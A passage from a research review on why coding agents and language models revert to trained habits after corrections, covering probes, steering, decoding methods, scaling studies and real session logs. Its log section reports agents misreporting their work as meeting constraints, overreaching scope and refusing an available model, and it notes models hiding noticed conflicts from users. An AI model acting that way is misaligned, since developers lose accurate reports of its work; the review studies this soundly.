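With labels like that, a probe for code can succeed by recognising the wording. Every conflict prompt contains a deprecation notice, so unless the true prompts contain a similar one, the probe needs no information about the model's own solution. Its accuracy also rises suspiciously early. It reaches 85–92% in the second layer, where the probes for facts still do little better than always answering "conflict". A probe for facts needs some knowledge of capitals to separate "The capital of France is Rome" from "The capital of France is Paris", because the two sentences have the same form. A better test for code would use the same deprecation notice in every prompt and vary only whether the model's solution had used the deprecated function.

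Bae and colleagues ran one test that reduces the problem. They trained probes on the facts and tested them on the code, where a probe can't rely on having learned the word "deprecated". Most of these probes scored close to 50%, the score a probe would get by giving every prompt the same answer. In the 8B model, however, accuracy rose to 63% at layer 19, 80.65% at layer 20 and 73% at layer 21. Bae and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models begin to develop a general representation of conflict.

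The probe results are at most a hint that the model registers the conflict internally. The 80.65% accuracy comes from the best of 32 layers in one of three models. In the 3B model, accuracy fell to 28% at layer 23, so that probe had picked up a difference between the two kinds of code prompt but mostly labeled them backwards. If a probe can reverse the labels by accident, the high accuracy could presumably be an accident too.

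### Better controls and newer models

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory are a poor test of which source the model used, because they confuse where an answer came from with how the model settled the disagreement. They built prompts that offered only one source. They removed a name from a Wikipedia passage if the model could recall it without help, so that the model had to use its memory, and left the name in if the model couldn't, so that it had to read the name from the passage.

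To test how much wording alone could reveal, the study also used classifiers that saw only the passages. These scored 0.65 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, while the best probes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes also worked on prompts with conflicts, and beat an earlier probe built for that purpose. So a model's activations seem to carry information about whether it is answering from memory or from the text. Nobody appears to have tried this on code, where such a probe could in principle warn that an agent was writing a call from memory even with the documentation in its context.

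Two studies, now mainly of historical interest, suggested that models detect a conflict before they pick a side. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) found a signal of conflict in a model's middle layers. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) found that this signal peaked at layers 13 and 14 in Llama3-8B, while the model's eventual choice of source became easiest to read at around layer 16. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) has since repeated this kind of analysis on Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-20B and found consistent trends across the two.

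The answers themselves seem to compete later in the network. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used the *logit lens*, a method that converts each layer's activations into next-token probabilities. In every model family they examined, the remembered answer and the one in the context separated clearly only in the second half of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied models whose training data contained contradictory facts, much as a coding model has seen both `utcnow()` and its successor. In GPT-2 XL, the competing memory appeared only in the last eight of 48 layers, after the model had apparently settled on an answer.

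These findings favour the idea that a model often registers a conflict internally, but the correction still fails to change its output. However, detecting one signal before another doesn't prove that the first causes the second, and nearly all of this work concerns one-line facts rather than coding habits.

Outside researchers usually can't see the activations of commercial models, so they look at what the models write. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models had reliably gotten right. On multiple-choice questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, so they sometimes noted the conflict but didn't tell the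 user.

For every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the remembered answer, which was the right outcome here because the documents were false. A developer's correction is usually right, so keeping the remembered answer in that case would count as reversion. Models may be less likely to follow the context when they notice a conflict, and may show no sign of having noticed one when they do follow it. However, this is a correlation, and a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it computes.

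### Steering the choice

If activations contain a direction that marks the choice between memory and context, pushing the model along it should change the answer. Bae and colleagues tried this at the layer where their probe had worked best. They averaged the activations over conflicting prompts to get **u** and over ordinary prompts to get **v**, then kept only the part of the difference that lies along the probe's weights θ, scaled to length 1:

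**s** = ((**u** − **v**) · θ) θ

If the difference is (3, 4) and θ is (1, 0), for example, **s** is (3, 0). While the model reads a conflicting prompt, they replace its activations **a** with

**a**′ = **a** ± **s**

using the plus sign to push it towards its memory and the minus sign to push it towards the context. They count a success when an answer that wasn't using the intended source switches to it.

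Steering the 8B model on code with a probe trained on facts succeeded in 12.6% of cases. The paper's abstract presents this as a 12.6% improvement over a random baseline, but the detailed results give 12.6% as the success rate itself, with no baseline alongside it. Without a baseline, it's hard to know how many answers would have switched after any disturbance of that size. Steering towards the correction, the more useful direction for a developer, succeeded in only 9.2% of cases. Probes trained on code did about as well with the 8B model, at 6% to 11%.

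Steering towards a particular *library* works much better. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) took the difference between a model's average activations on prompts for one option and on prompts for its rival, across five pairs such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations as it wrote code. In three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this substantially shifted which option the model used, often even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other one. Steering towards common options such as Python and NumPy was generally easier than steering towards rarer ones, and steering too strongly made the code repetitive or incomplete.

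So a model can process a clear request for one library and still write the other if its internal state is pushed far enough in that direction. The view that habits are trained preferences depends on this being possible, but here the researchers applied the push. They didn't test whether the same direction is active when a model reverts by itself, or whether post-training had put it there.

### Memory heads and context heads

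Some researchers have tried to find the parts of a model responsible for each side of the conflict. The obvious candidates are *attention heads*, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 in total.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave the original account in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They gave two language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome", then asked for the capital. They measured how sensitive each answer was to each attention head's output, and identified *memory heads*, which retrieve "Paris" from what the model has learned, and *context heads*, which copy "Rome" from the prompt. Both act in the later layers, and the conflict arises when the model combines their outputs. On average across eight models, switching off selected heads raised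 the use of the context from 50.3% to 88.8%, and switching off others raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%.

In one of their experiments, the prompt contained both the true statement and the false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the prompt and no longer retrieved it from memory. A coding model may likewise copy old calls from the project's code. If so, the habit in its weights only influences whether it follows the old calls or the correction, both of which are in its prompt.

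Heads don't divide neatly into the two kinds. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared one-sentence conflicts with coherent passages that supported the same false answer, using Google's Gemma 2B. It ranked heads by their effect on one-sentence conflicts, and two of the top four had the opposite effect with a passage. Switching off one of these heads made the answer in the context 13 percentage points more likely with a one-sentence conflict and 17 points less likely with a passage.

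Combining helpful changes could also reduce their benefit. In tests with passages, switching off the best single head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 12%, and switching off the best three raised it to 24%, but switching off the best ten raised it to only 14%. What a head does depends on what the earlier layers send it, so changing one head can change what later heads do. Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, selects only heads that help with every kind of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' normal outputs, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run.

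Heads that switch roles fit the behaviour Fouilhé and colleagues saw in models' outputs. They tested 31 models on questions like Jin and colleagues' and found that the phrasing of the question alone could change how often a model used its memory by up to 95 percentage points. Adding about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells after the false statement made some models follow the statement much more often and others much less, with drops of up to 39 points in the Ministral-3 family. A correction that works in one place may therefore fail a few paragraphs later, even if nothing in between contradicts it.

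They also compared models before and after post-training, which should make a difference if habits are preferences. On average across six kinds of fact, Ministral-3's instruction-tuned versions used their memory 21 points more often than the base models, while its reasoning versions used it 5 points less often. Post-training can evidently change how much a model relies on its context, but not in a consistent direction.

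The failures also involve parts of the model other than attention. When Rana banned words that the model would almost certainly have used, attention in the final layer made the banned word less likely in both successes and failures. The layer's other component, a *feed-forward network* that processes each token separately, made it more likely, especially in the failures. The differences between successes and failures in these two components add up to about 3.2 in log-odds, enough to make the banned word over 20 times as likely relative to an alternative. Without the ban, the two groups of prompts had looked nearly identical. So in these failures the ban did reach the layers that choose the word, but had too little effect there.

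### Amplifying the correction

If a correction registers but has too little effect, one remedy is to amplify it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a way to do this without retraining, called *context-aware decoding*. At each token, the model makes one prediction with the context and another without it. The method then exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

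The scores are *logits*, which the model converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0, nothing changes. For a choice between two calls, the formula amounts to

adjusted odds = odds with context × (odds with context / odds without context)^α

Suppose a model writes the new time call 2% of the time without a correction and 40% of the time with one. The correction multiplies the odds of the new call by about 33, from 1:49 to 2:3, but the model still usually reverts. With α = 1, the method multiplies the odds by about 33 again, to about 22:1, so the model writes the new call 96% of the time.

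In Bigelow and colleagues' terms, this raises the strength of the evidence to the power 1 + α. If a correction doesn't change the odds, the method has nothing to amplify, and if it backfires, as some of Rana's bans did, the method would make it backfire more. So where the method works, the correction must have registered at least partly. It worked well on the models of 2023, raising the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 9.6% to 37.7% on questions about passages with swapped names.

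It can also make correct answers wrong, because it amplifies every effect of the context, including the unhelpful ones. Later methods therefore replace the fixed α. For example, *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that AdaCAD adjusts the strength at each token according to how much the two predictions differ.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, go further by separating the passage from the instruction to use it. Their method makes a prediction with the full prompt, one with an unrelated passage, and one with the opposite instruction, which tells the model to ignore the passage. It then adds both differences to the full prompt's score, with strengths of 0.5 for the passage and 1.0 for the instruction. These are the average scores for six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters:

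| Method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 67.4 | 75.5 |

In their measurements, when the passage contradicted the model's memory, replacing the passage moved the log-odds between the two answers about seven times as far as reversing the instruction did. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a model can't give a swapped name it has never read, so the result may be weaker support than it seems for the view that corrections need more substance. Most coding models already know `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`, so an instruction to use it may have more effect. Even in these tests, reversing the instruction changed the odds by a factor of 4 in the least affected model and over 4,000 in the most affected.

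Changing the model's internals, as JuICE does, can work better still. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B gave the answer the context called for 43% of the time by default, 47% when prompted to do so, 51% with context-aware decoding and 67% with JuICE.

None of these methods is much use yet to a developer whose agent keeps writing `utcnow()`. Context-aware decoding needs the model's full next-token probabilities and at least one extra prediction per token, and JuICE needs access to the model's activations, so only the provider of a commercial agent could apply them. The tests also used short answers about facts and quotations. In a coding session, someone would first have to decide which part of the context to amplify, because the context can also include project code full of old calls.

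## Do larger and newer models revert less?

Developers usually can't edit an agent's activations, but they can switch to another model. It isn't obvious whether a larger or newer one would stick to a correction better. A larger model memorizes more of its training text, and more firmly, so it might go back to `utcnow()` more often, but it also follows instructions better, which might make it go back less often. By 2023, researchers had good evidence for both predictions.

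### Swapping `len` and `print`

Python lets a programmer exchange the names of two built-in functions in a single line. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether language models take such a line into account. Their example begins like this:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `len` prints things and `print` measures their length, so the function's body should be `len(print(x))`. The familiar `print(len(x))` would print `x` itself and then crash.

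They took 1,000 functions from public Python projects and put a swap of this kind before each one. A model then read the swap, the function's name and its description. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to two possible bodies, the original one (now wrong) and one with the two names exchanged:

loss = −log( P(correct body) / (P(correct body) + P(original body)) )

A model with no preference would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A higher loss means a stronger preference for the original body.

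Every model scored this way preferred the original body every time. In GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, two families trained mostly on ordinary text, the loss also rose with size. The larger models were more confident in the same mistakes, but didn't make more of them, since the smaller ones already got everything wrong.

Size mattered less in models trained on code. The loss was mostly similar across sizes of Salesforce's CodeGen models, although the versions with extra Python training did worse than the multi-language versions they started from. That fits the view that frequent patterns are harder to correct.

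The chat models didn't report probabilities, so the researchers showed them both programs and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and the larger one did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

This is an extreme test because few coding habits could have a stronger prior. `len` and `print` are among the most common names in Python, and almost nobody swaps them. The correction was also a single line with no explanation.

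### Misquotations and flipped labels

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest to find tasks that larger models do worse. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes, and three of the winners set a familiar pattern against an instruction:

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Correct answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its typo | "prios" | "priors" |
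| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | "heavy" | "fonder" |
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after redefining π as 462 | 4 | 3 |

People found these tasks easy, but larger models generally did worse on them than smaller ones, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. Training on human ratings didn't reliably help. On Resisting Correction, performance fell more steeply with size in two series of models that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained this way.

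In another winning task, the prompt told the model to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Beyond a certain size, larger models did worse, apparently because they were better at following instructions and so followed the ones in the sentences. A coding model that responds strongly to the latest request might likewise drop an earlier correction that seems to conflict with it.

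*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks recovered in still larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on all eleven either recovered at larger sizes or stayed flat.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that larger models were better at overriding what they had learned in training. The prompts contained worked examples with the labels reversed, such as 16 positive film reviews labelled negative and 16 negative ones labelled positive. The model then labelled a new review, and the researchers scored its answer against the true label. A model that ignored the examples would score well above 50%, and one that followed them perfectly would score close to 0%.

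Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels in their examples were reversed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it mostly followed the examples. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions tuned to follow instructions never did worse than guessing.

Tuning doesn't always have that effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training models on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols, so that they have to learn each label's meaning from the prompt. This training restored the models' ability to follow reversed labels, even though it included no reversed labels. Small models still struggle without such training. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), models with 1 to 12 billion parameters matched reversed labels only about half the time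 on two sets of reviews, which is no better than chance.

### How both results can be true

Two OpenAI models appear in both the label and the function-swap experiments, and their ranking differs between the two. With reversed labels, text-davinci-002 mostly followed the examples, while the original GPT-3 model, davinci, did no better than guessing. With swapped functions, text-davinci-002 did worse than davinci.

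The amount of evidence could explain this. Models saw a single line stating the function swap, but 32 examples of the reversed labels. In Bigelow and colleagues' rule, the odds after reading the context depend on the prior and the evidence, and a larger model could both have a stronger prior and learn more from each example.

A large model could revert more than a small one after a few examples of the new pattern, but less after many. To use invented numbers, suppose a small model starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the old pattern, and each example of the new one divides those odds by 1.05. A large model starts at 100 to 1, but each example divides its odds by 1.3. After one example, the odds of using the old pattern are 9.5 to 1 for the small model and 77 to 1 for the large one. From the 11th example on, the large model is less likely to use the old pattern. After 32, the odds are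 still about 2 to 1 in favour of the old pattern for the small model, but 44 to 1 in favour of the new one for the large model. Real examples add less evidence as they accumulate, but the ranking could still reverse.

Sometimes a little extra evidence in the prompt is enough to change a model's answer. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, a false statement about a country's capital. When the prompt contained the statement twice, models of every size preferred the false capital 85% to 97% of the time. A larger coding model may therefore resist a passing remark but quickly adopt a pattern that several files already follow.

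### Reasoning models and swapped operators

Many coding models now reason at length before answering, but none of the 2023 models did. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a test much like the function swap on 11 later models, including several reasoning models. Each model was given programs in a small version of C, along with formal rules for what every symbol does, and had to work out the final values of the program's variables. One condition exchanged familiar meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. Another replaced the familiar symbols with characters from an ancient Caucasian script.

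These are some of the results on 162 short programs, with the rules written in one of two notations:

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 29% | 4% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason in steps | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B | 88% | 2% | 58% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
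| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Learning new rules was only part of the difficulty. When Llama 3.3 reasoned in steps, it handled most programs with symbols it had hardly ever seen, but almost none in which `+` meant minus. Most of the models could also match the formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly, so they understood the new rule but didn't apply it.

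Size alone made no difference on the swapped operators. Without reasoning, models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters all scored between 4% and 6%. Reasoning didn't reliably help either. Some reasoning models did well, but DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model scored 2%, and QwQ's score fell from 71% to 7% when the researchers wrote the same rules in the other notation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro largely solved the short programs, which were typically 19 lines long. On randomly generated programs of about 800 lines, it scored 69% with the usual meanings but 26% or 39% with swapped ones, depending on the notation. With unfamiliar symbols, it scored 49% or 47%. Much of the drop therefore came from applying new rules over a long program, but the familiar meanings seem to have caused further errors. The experiment tested reading code rather than writing it, and wrong answers could have causes other than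 a symbol's old meaning. Still, it suggests that a model can follow a correction almost perfectly in a short task and fail in a long one.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reused the contest's tasks and varied how long Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini reasoned before answering. On Resisting Correction, all three did better with more reasoning. On Redefine, Sonnet 4 improved and the other two stayed about the same. But on Memo Trap, Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, although reasoning for longer didn't lower its score further. The experiment compared different amounts of reasoning within each model, so it doesn't show whether larger models still do worse on these tasks.

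### Familiar and invented facts

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) looked for a subtler effect of memory in nine more recent models. The researchers wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia article introductions. Some answers were stated in the text, while others required arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another inference. The researchers then made ten versions of each article with invented names, numbers and dates, keeping the logic intact so that totals still added up and lifespans stayed realistic. A model that relied only on the text should have done equally well on the real and invented versions.

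All nine models did worse on the invented versions. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.37 points, from 78.25% to 76.88%. More capable models were more accurate on both versions, but they weren't consistently less dependent on familiar material. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 15.7%, comes from one small model on one type of question.

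The errors were rarely reversions. When the invented details changed the correct answer and a model got a reasoning question wrong, it gave the real article's answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2.0% of its 325 errors. Familiar names and numbers seem to help models reason in some way that doesn't involve recalling the answer.

A fully invented article doesn't contradict anything the model remembers, so it tests how the model handles unfamiliar information more than how it handles conflicting information. Articles that mixed real and invented details came closer to testing conflict. As the researchers replaced more of the details, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. If the same pattern holds for code, models could be least likely to follow a new pattern halfway through a migration, when the code contains both old and new calls.

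Reasoning made the models more accurate but didn't close the gap between real and invented articles. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real articles and by 12.6 points on those about invented ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, which has adjustable reasoning effort, going from low to medium effort raised accuracy on both kinds of article, and going to high lowered both scores slightly. The gap stayed between 3.1 and 4.4 points at all three settings.

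### Size, recency and reasoning

Larger models do seem more likely to use a remembered answer. Across the 31 open models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between size and use of the remembered answer was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model used its memory more. Part of this correlation arises simply because many of the smaller models had never learned who wrote the books in the questions, so they had no answer to remember. The correlations were 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which all but the smallest models mostly knew, and 0.77 to 0.81 for the other four kinds of fact. The weaker correlations are the better guide to common coding habits, because any current coding model knows `utcnow()`.

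Following a correction in code also takes more skill than repeating a false capital city, because the model has to solve the problem another way. Larger models are better at that, which may explain why the results of Bae and colleagues differ between the two tasks. They conclude that larger models rely more on memory, and their results on capitals support this, because the 1B model accepted the false capital 48% of the time and the 8B model only 0.5%. In code, however, the two larger models avoided a banned function more often than the 1B model did.

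Stronger models also did better in other tests with deprecated functions. Wang and colleagues' comment worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on their smallest model, and the bare notice in *When LLMs Lag Behind* worked far better on GPT-4o mini than on CodeLlama-13B. Cipollone and colleagues found a smaller gap between stable and evolving functions in GPT-5.5 than in their weakest model. These models differ in training as well as size, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

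Newer training data should help with older changes. A model trained today has seen far more uses of `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` than one trained in 2023, so its old habit should be weaker and easier to correct. Newer data doesn't help with a function deprecated last month, because almost all the existing code still uses it. For recent changes, how well the model uses the correction matters more, and newer models seem to be better at that too. In Google's tests, the skill that explained the current SDKs helped Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview far more than it helped the older Gemini 2.5 models.

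Reasoning probably helps most when the model thinks about the relevant line just before writing it. In a coding session, it may instead reason about the overall task and then write several hundred lines, in which a call to get the current time is a minor detail.

Developers also give stronger models longer jobs, which can cancel out the benefit of a lower reversion rate per call. Suppose a new model reverts once in 200 calls instead of once in 21, but the developer now gives it jobs of 400 calls instead of 40. The chance of at least one reversion per job is still about 86%.

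## How often are habits to blame in real coding sessions?

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a correction and checked what it wrote next. They show that a habit can survive a correction, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. To measure that, researchers have to read logs of real sessions and work out why each failure happened, and the logs seldom make the cause clear.

The main source, a study by Tang and colleagues, covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. About 12,200 of the sessions used agents built into code editors, such as Cursor, and the rest used agents that run in a terminal, such as Claude Code.

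### Sorting 16,118 complaints by cause

Tang and colleagues counted only failures that the developer had corrected or complained about. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed every such failure, with quotations as evidence, which produced 29,896 candidates. In a second pass, the model discarded nearly half of them, often because the agent might have done the disputed work outside the visible chat. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

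GPT-5.4 then assigned each episode one cause, or two in 6% of cases, so the shares below add up to 106%. The episode counts are calculated from the shares.

| Cause | What it means | Share | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | The agent broke a clear instruction for no visible reason | 36.49% | 5,880 |
| Cannot determine | The log doesn't reveal the cause | 26.85% | 4,330 |
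| Underspecified instruction | The request was open to more than one reading | 15.36% | 2,480 |
| Premature action | The agent acted before checking the project | 11.11% | 1,790 |
| Scope overreach | The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.47% | 1,530 |
| Context loss | The agent contradicted something settled earlier | 4.30% | 690 |
| Default-driven override | The agent followed its default over a stated preference | 2.44% | 390 |

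The closest match to a habit is default-driven override, which the labelling instructions describe as a "prior overriding stated instruction". It occurred about once every 52 sessions. Some cases came from outdated knowledge, as when an agent refused to use a model the developer had available, such as gpt-oss:20b. In others, the developer wanted a minimal script, but the agent added edge-case checks for data the program had already validated.

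### Why 2.44% is closer to a floor

An agent that goes back to `utcnow()` rarely gives a reason. The log shows the instruction and the violation, and the labelling rules classify such a case as an "instruction-following failure". The rules also required GPT-5.4 to choose "cannot determine" rather than speculate about the agent's training or internal state. GPT-5.4 therefore attributed a failure to habit only when the conversation contained evidence of it. Among the episodes where an agent violated an explicit constraint, which should include most reversions, 73.68% of the cause labels were for unexplained failures and 4.91% were for defaults.

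Tang and colleagues report that direct evidence in the log supports 94.18% of the "instruction-following failure" labels. That evidence can show that the developer gave a clear instruction and the agent broke it, but it can't rule out habit as the reason.

Some reversions may also be counted under "context loss". That label covers any output that contradicts an earlier decision, whether the agent had forgotten the decision or just didn't consult it. In one example, an agent went back to an earlier interface style. That was a reversion if the developer's request was still in the agent's context.

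The count also misses habits that developers don't notice. A deprecated call that still runs will often draw no complaint. The agent's report can also hide the problem. In about 1,000 episodes, the agent broke a constraint and also misreported its work, for example by claiming to have met a condition that it hadn't. The developers in these episodes found out, but others presumably believed such reports and didn't object.

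The logs don't show how far above 2.44% the true figure is. If habits caused one in ten of the unexplained instruction failures, their share of all episodes would be about 6%. If they also caused one in ten of the episodes with no known cause, it would be about 9%. If they caused half of each group, it would be about 34%.

The true share could also be lower than 2.44%, because GPT-5.4 may have put too many episodes in this category. Its cause labels matched the experts' agreed labels 72% of the time on a sample of 100 episodes. A sample that size would contain only two or three default-driven overrides, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the accuracy of that label. Even a low rate of mislabeling can greatly inflate a rare category. If GPT-5.4 had wrongly moved just 2% of the unexplained failures into this category, they would account for about 120 of the 390 episodes in it.

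The label also covers cases where nobody had corrected the agent, like the PowerShell one. The 390 episodes are therefore a rough lower estimate of how often defaults cause trouble, but the agent may have returned to a corrected habit in only some of them.

### Fewer problems, but more broken constraints among them

From February 2025 to April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by about 12 per 100 developer messages, based on the fitted trend. Better models probably explain part of the drop. The growing use of terminal agents may also explain part of it, since their sessions had 5.1 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13.2 in code editors. Developers usually give terminal agents larger jobs and may comment less on each step.

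Meanwhile, broken constraints made up a growing share of the episodes in both editors and terminals, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share. Constraint violations may still have become rarer, but more slowly than the other problems. To use invented numbers, if episodes fell from 15 to 5 per 100 messages and the share with a broken constraint rose from 30% to 45%, violations would fall from 4.5 to about 2.3 per 100 messages.

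Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour working code because respect for a developer's constraints is harder to measure. Their explanation, which they didn't test, fits the view that training creates habits. Developers may also have been giving agents more rules, and so more chances to break one.

Problems tended to recur from one session to the next. The chance that a session contained at least one episode was 0.519 if the project's previous session had contained one, and 0.336 if it hadn't. Habits would produce this pattern, because the agent usually has the same weights in the next session, while corrections typed into the previous chat are gone. But so would a confusing codebase or a developer who complains readily. A repeated problem also doesn't count as reversion if the correction is gone.

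### How often developers push back

Tang and colleagues' terminal sessions included 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers who use a recording tool called Entire. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the September 2026 version, which has grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from 707 projects. In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% counting the times they interrupted the agent.

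That is about nine times the rate of episodes that Tang and colleagues found in terminal sessions, so the frequency of "problems" depends heavily on the definition. Baumann and colleagues count corrections, rejections (such as "undo that") and reports that something doesn't work. Their corrections include cases where the developer supplies missing information or changes their mind, as in "on second thought, skip the tests". Tang and colleagues can also count several complaints about the same problem as one episode. The labels from the small model that classified the prompts matched human labels 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback, and 67% of the time on which kind.

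Developers also reject code without complaining. Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and developers deleted most of the rest. If a developer replaces `utcnow()` by hand and doesn't mention it, a study that looks for complaints, like Tang and colleagues', will miss it. SWE-chat links each session to the resulting commit line by line, so researchers could search it for old calls that developers replaced themselves.

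Complaints may become a worse guide to how common habits are as developers hand over more of the work. In February 2026, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in under 20% of sessions. By the autumn, they did so in over half. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when both wrote code. The code may have been better or, as Baumann and colleagues point out, people may have checked it less. If they checked it less, they could have complained less often about habits that were just as common.

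### Code that gets worse between turns

*An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often nine kinds of problem occurred in 378 coding chats with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other chatbots. Restoring an error the model had already fixed, which looks like a clear case of reversion, had a rate of only 1.10%. The rate was 3.22% for doing something the model had been told not to do, and 28.63% for breaking working code while changing something else. The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages refer to chats or to single turns.

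Most of the broken code probably had little to do with habits. In one chat, a user asked the model to fix the network connection in a script that sent formatted HTML emails. The model rewrote more of the script than it needed to, and the new version sent plain text.

Even an error that returns after a correction can have a cause other than habit. One user asked for a text diagram of a chessboard after a pawn's opening move. The first diagram left the pawn on its old square. After the user complained, the model cleared that square but didn't put the pawn on its new one. When the user pointed this out, the model drew the first diagram again. That diagram was still in the conversation, so the model may have copied it rather than fallen back on a habit from training.

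One of the broken prohibitions is a much better example of a habit. A user told the model not to put the programming language's name on code blocks, not to repeat import statements, and to reply only "Received" to pasted material unless asked to do something with it. The model restated the rules correctly. The user then pasted some code with a reminder not to repeat the imports, and the model immediately went back to the usual chatbot response to code, sending a rewritten version with the language's name and the imports included.

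Zhang and colleagues also tested six newer models, with GPT-4 acting as the user. Restored errors remained rare, at 0.5% to 3.7%, and broken prohibitions ranged from 1.1% to 5.5%. Broken functionality varied far more, from 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Whose sessions are in the logs

Tang and colleagues, like Baumann and colleagues, studied developers who chose to publish their sessions. They are probably early adopters working on open-source projects, and both samples are tiny compared with total use. By comparison, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions sampled in June 2026 alone in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the project that develops Entire. SWE-chat's logs also omit sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent had written, so some of the worst failures are missing.

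Data from inside a company avoids some of these problems. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used classifiers to search about 42,900 agent runs at Meta for misbehaviour, whether or not anyone had complained. The agent failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of them. In a separate comparison, the rate was 18.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% for Claude Opus 4.5.

One of their examples looks like a default behavior. A developer asked the agent to review code with a particular tool, and it ignored the tool and read through the changes itself. But the category also includes overlong explanations, missed details and excessive editing, and Nanda and colleagues didn't separate the causes. Their figure suggests that ignored instructions are common in private projects too, but we can't tell from it how many involve habits.

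### Logs that could identify a habit

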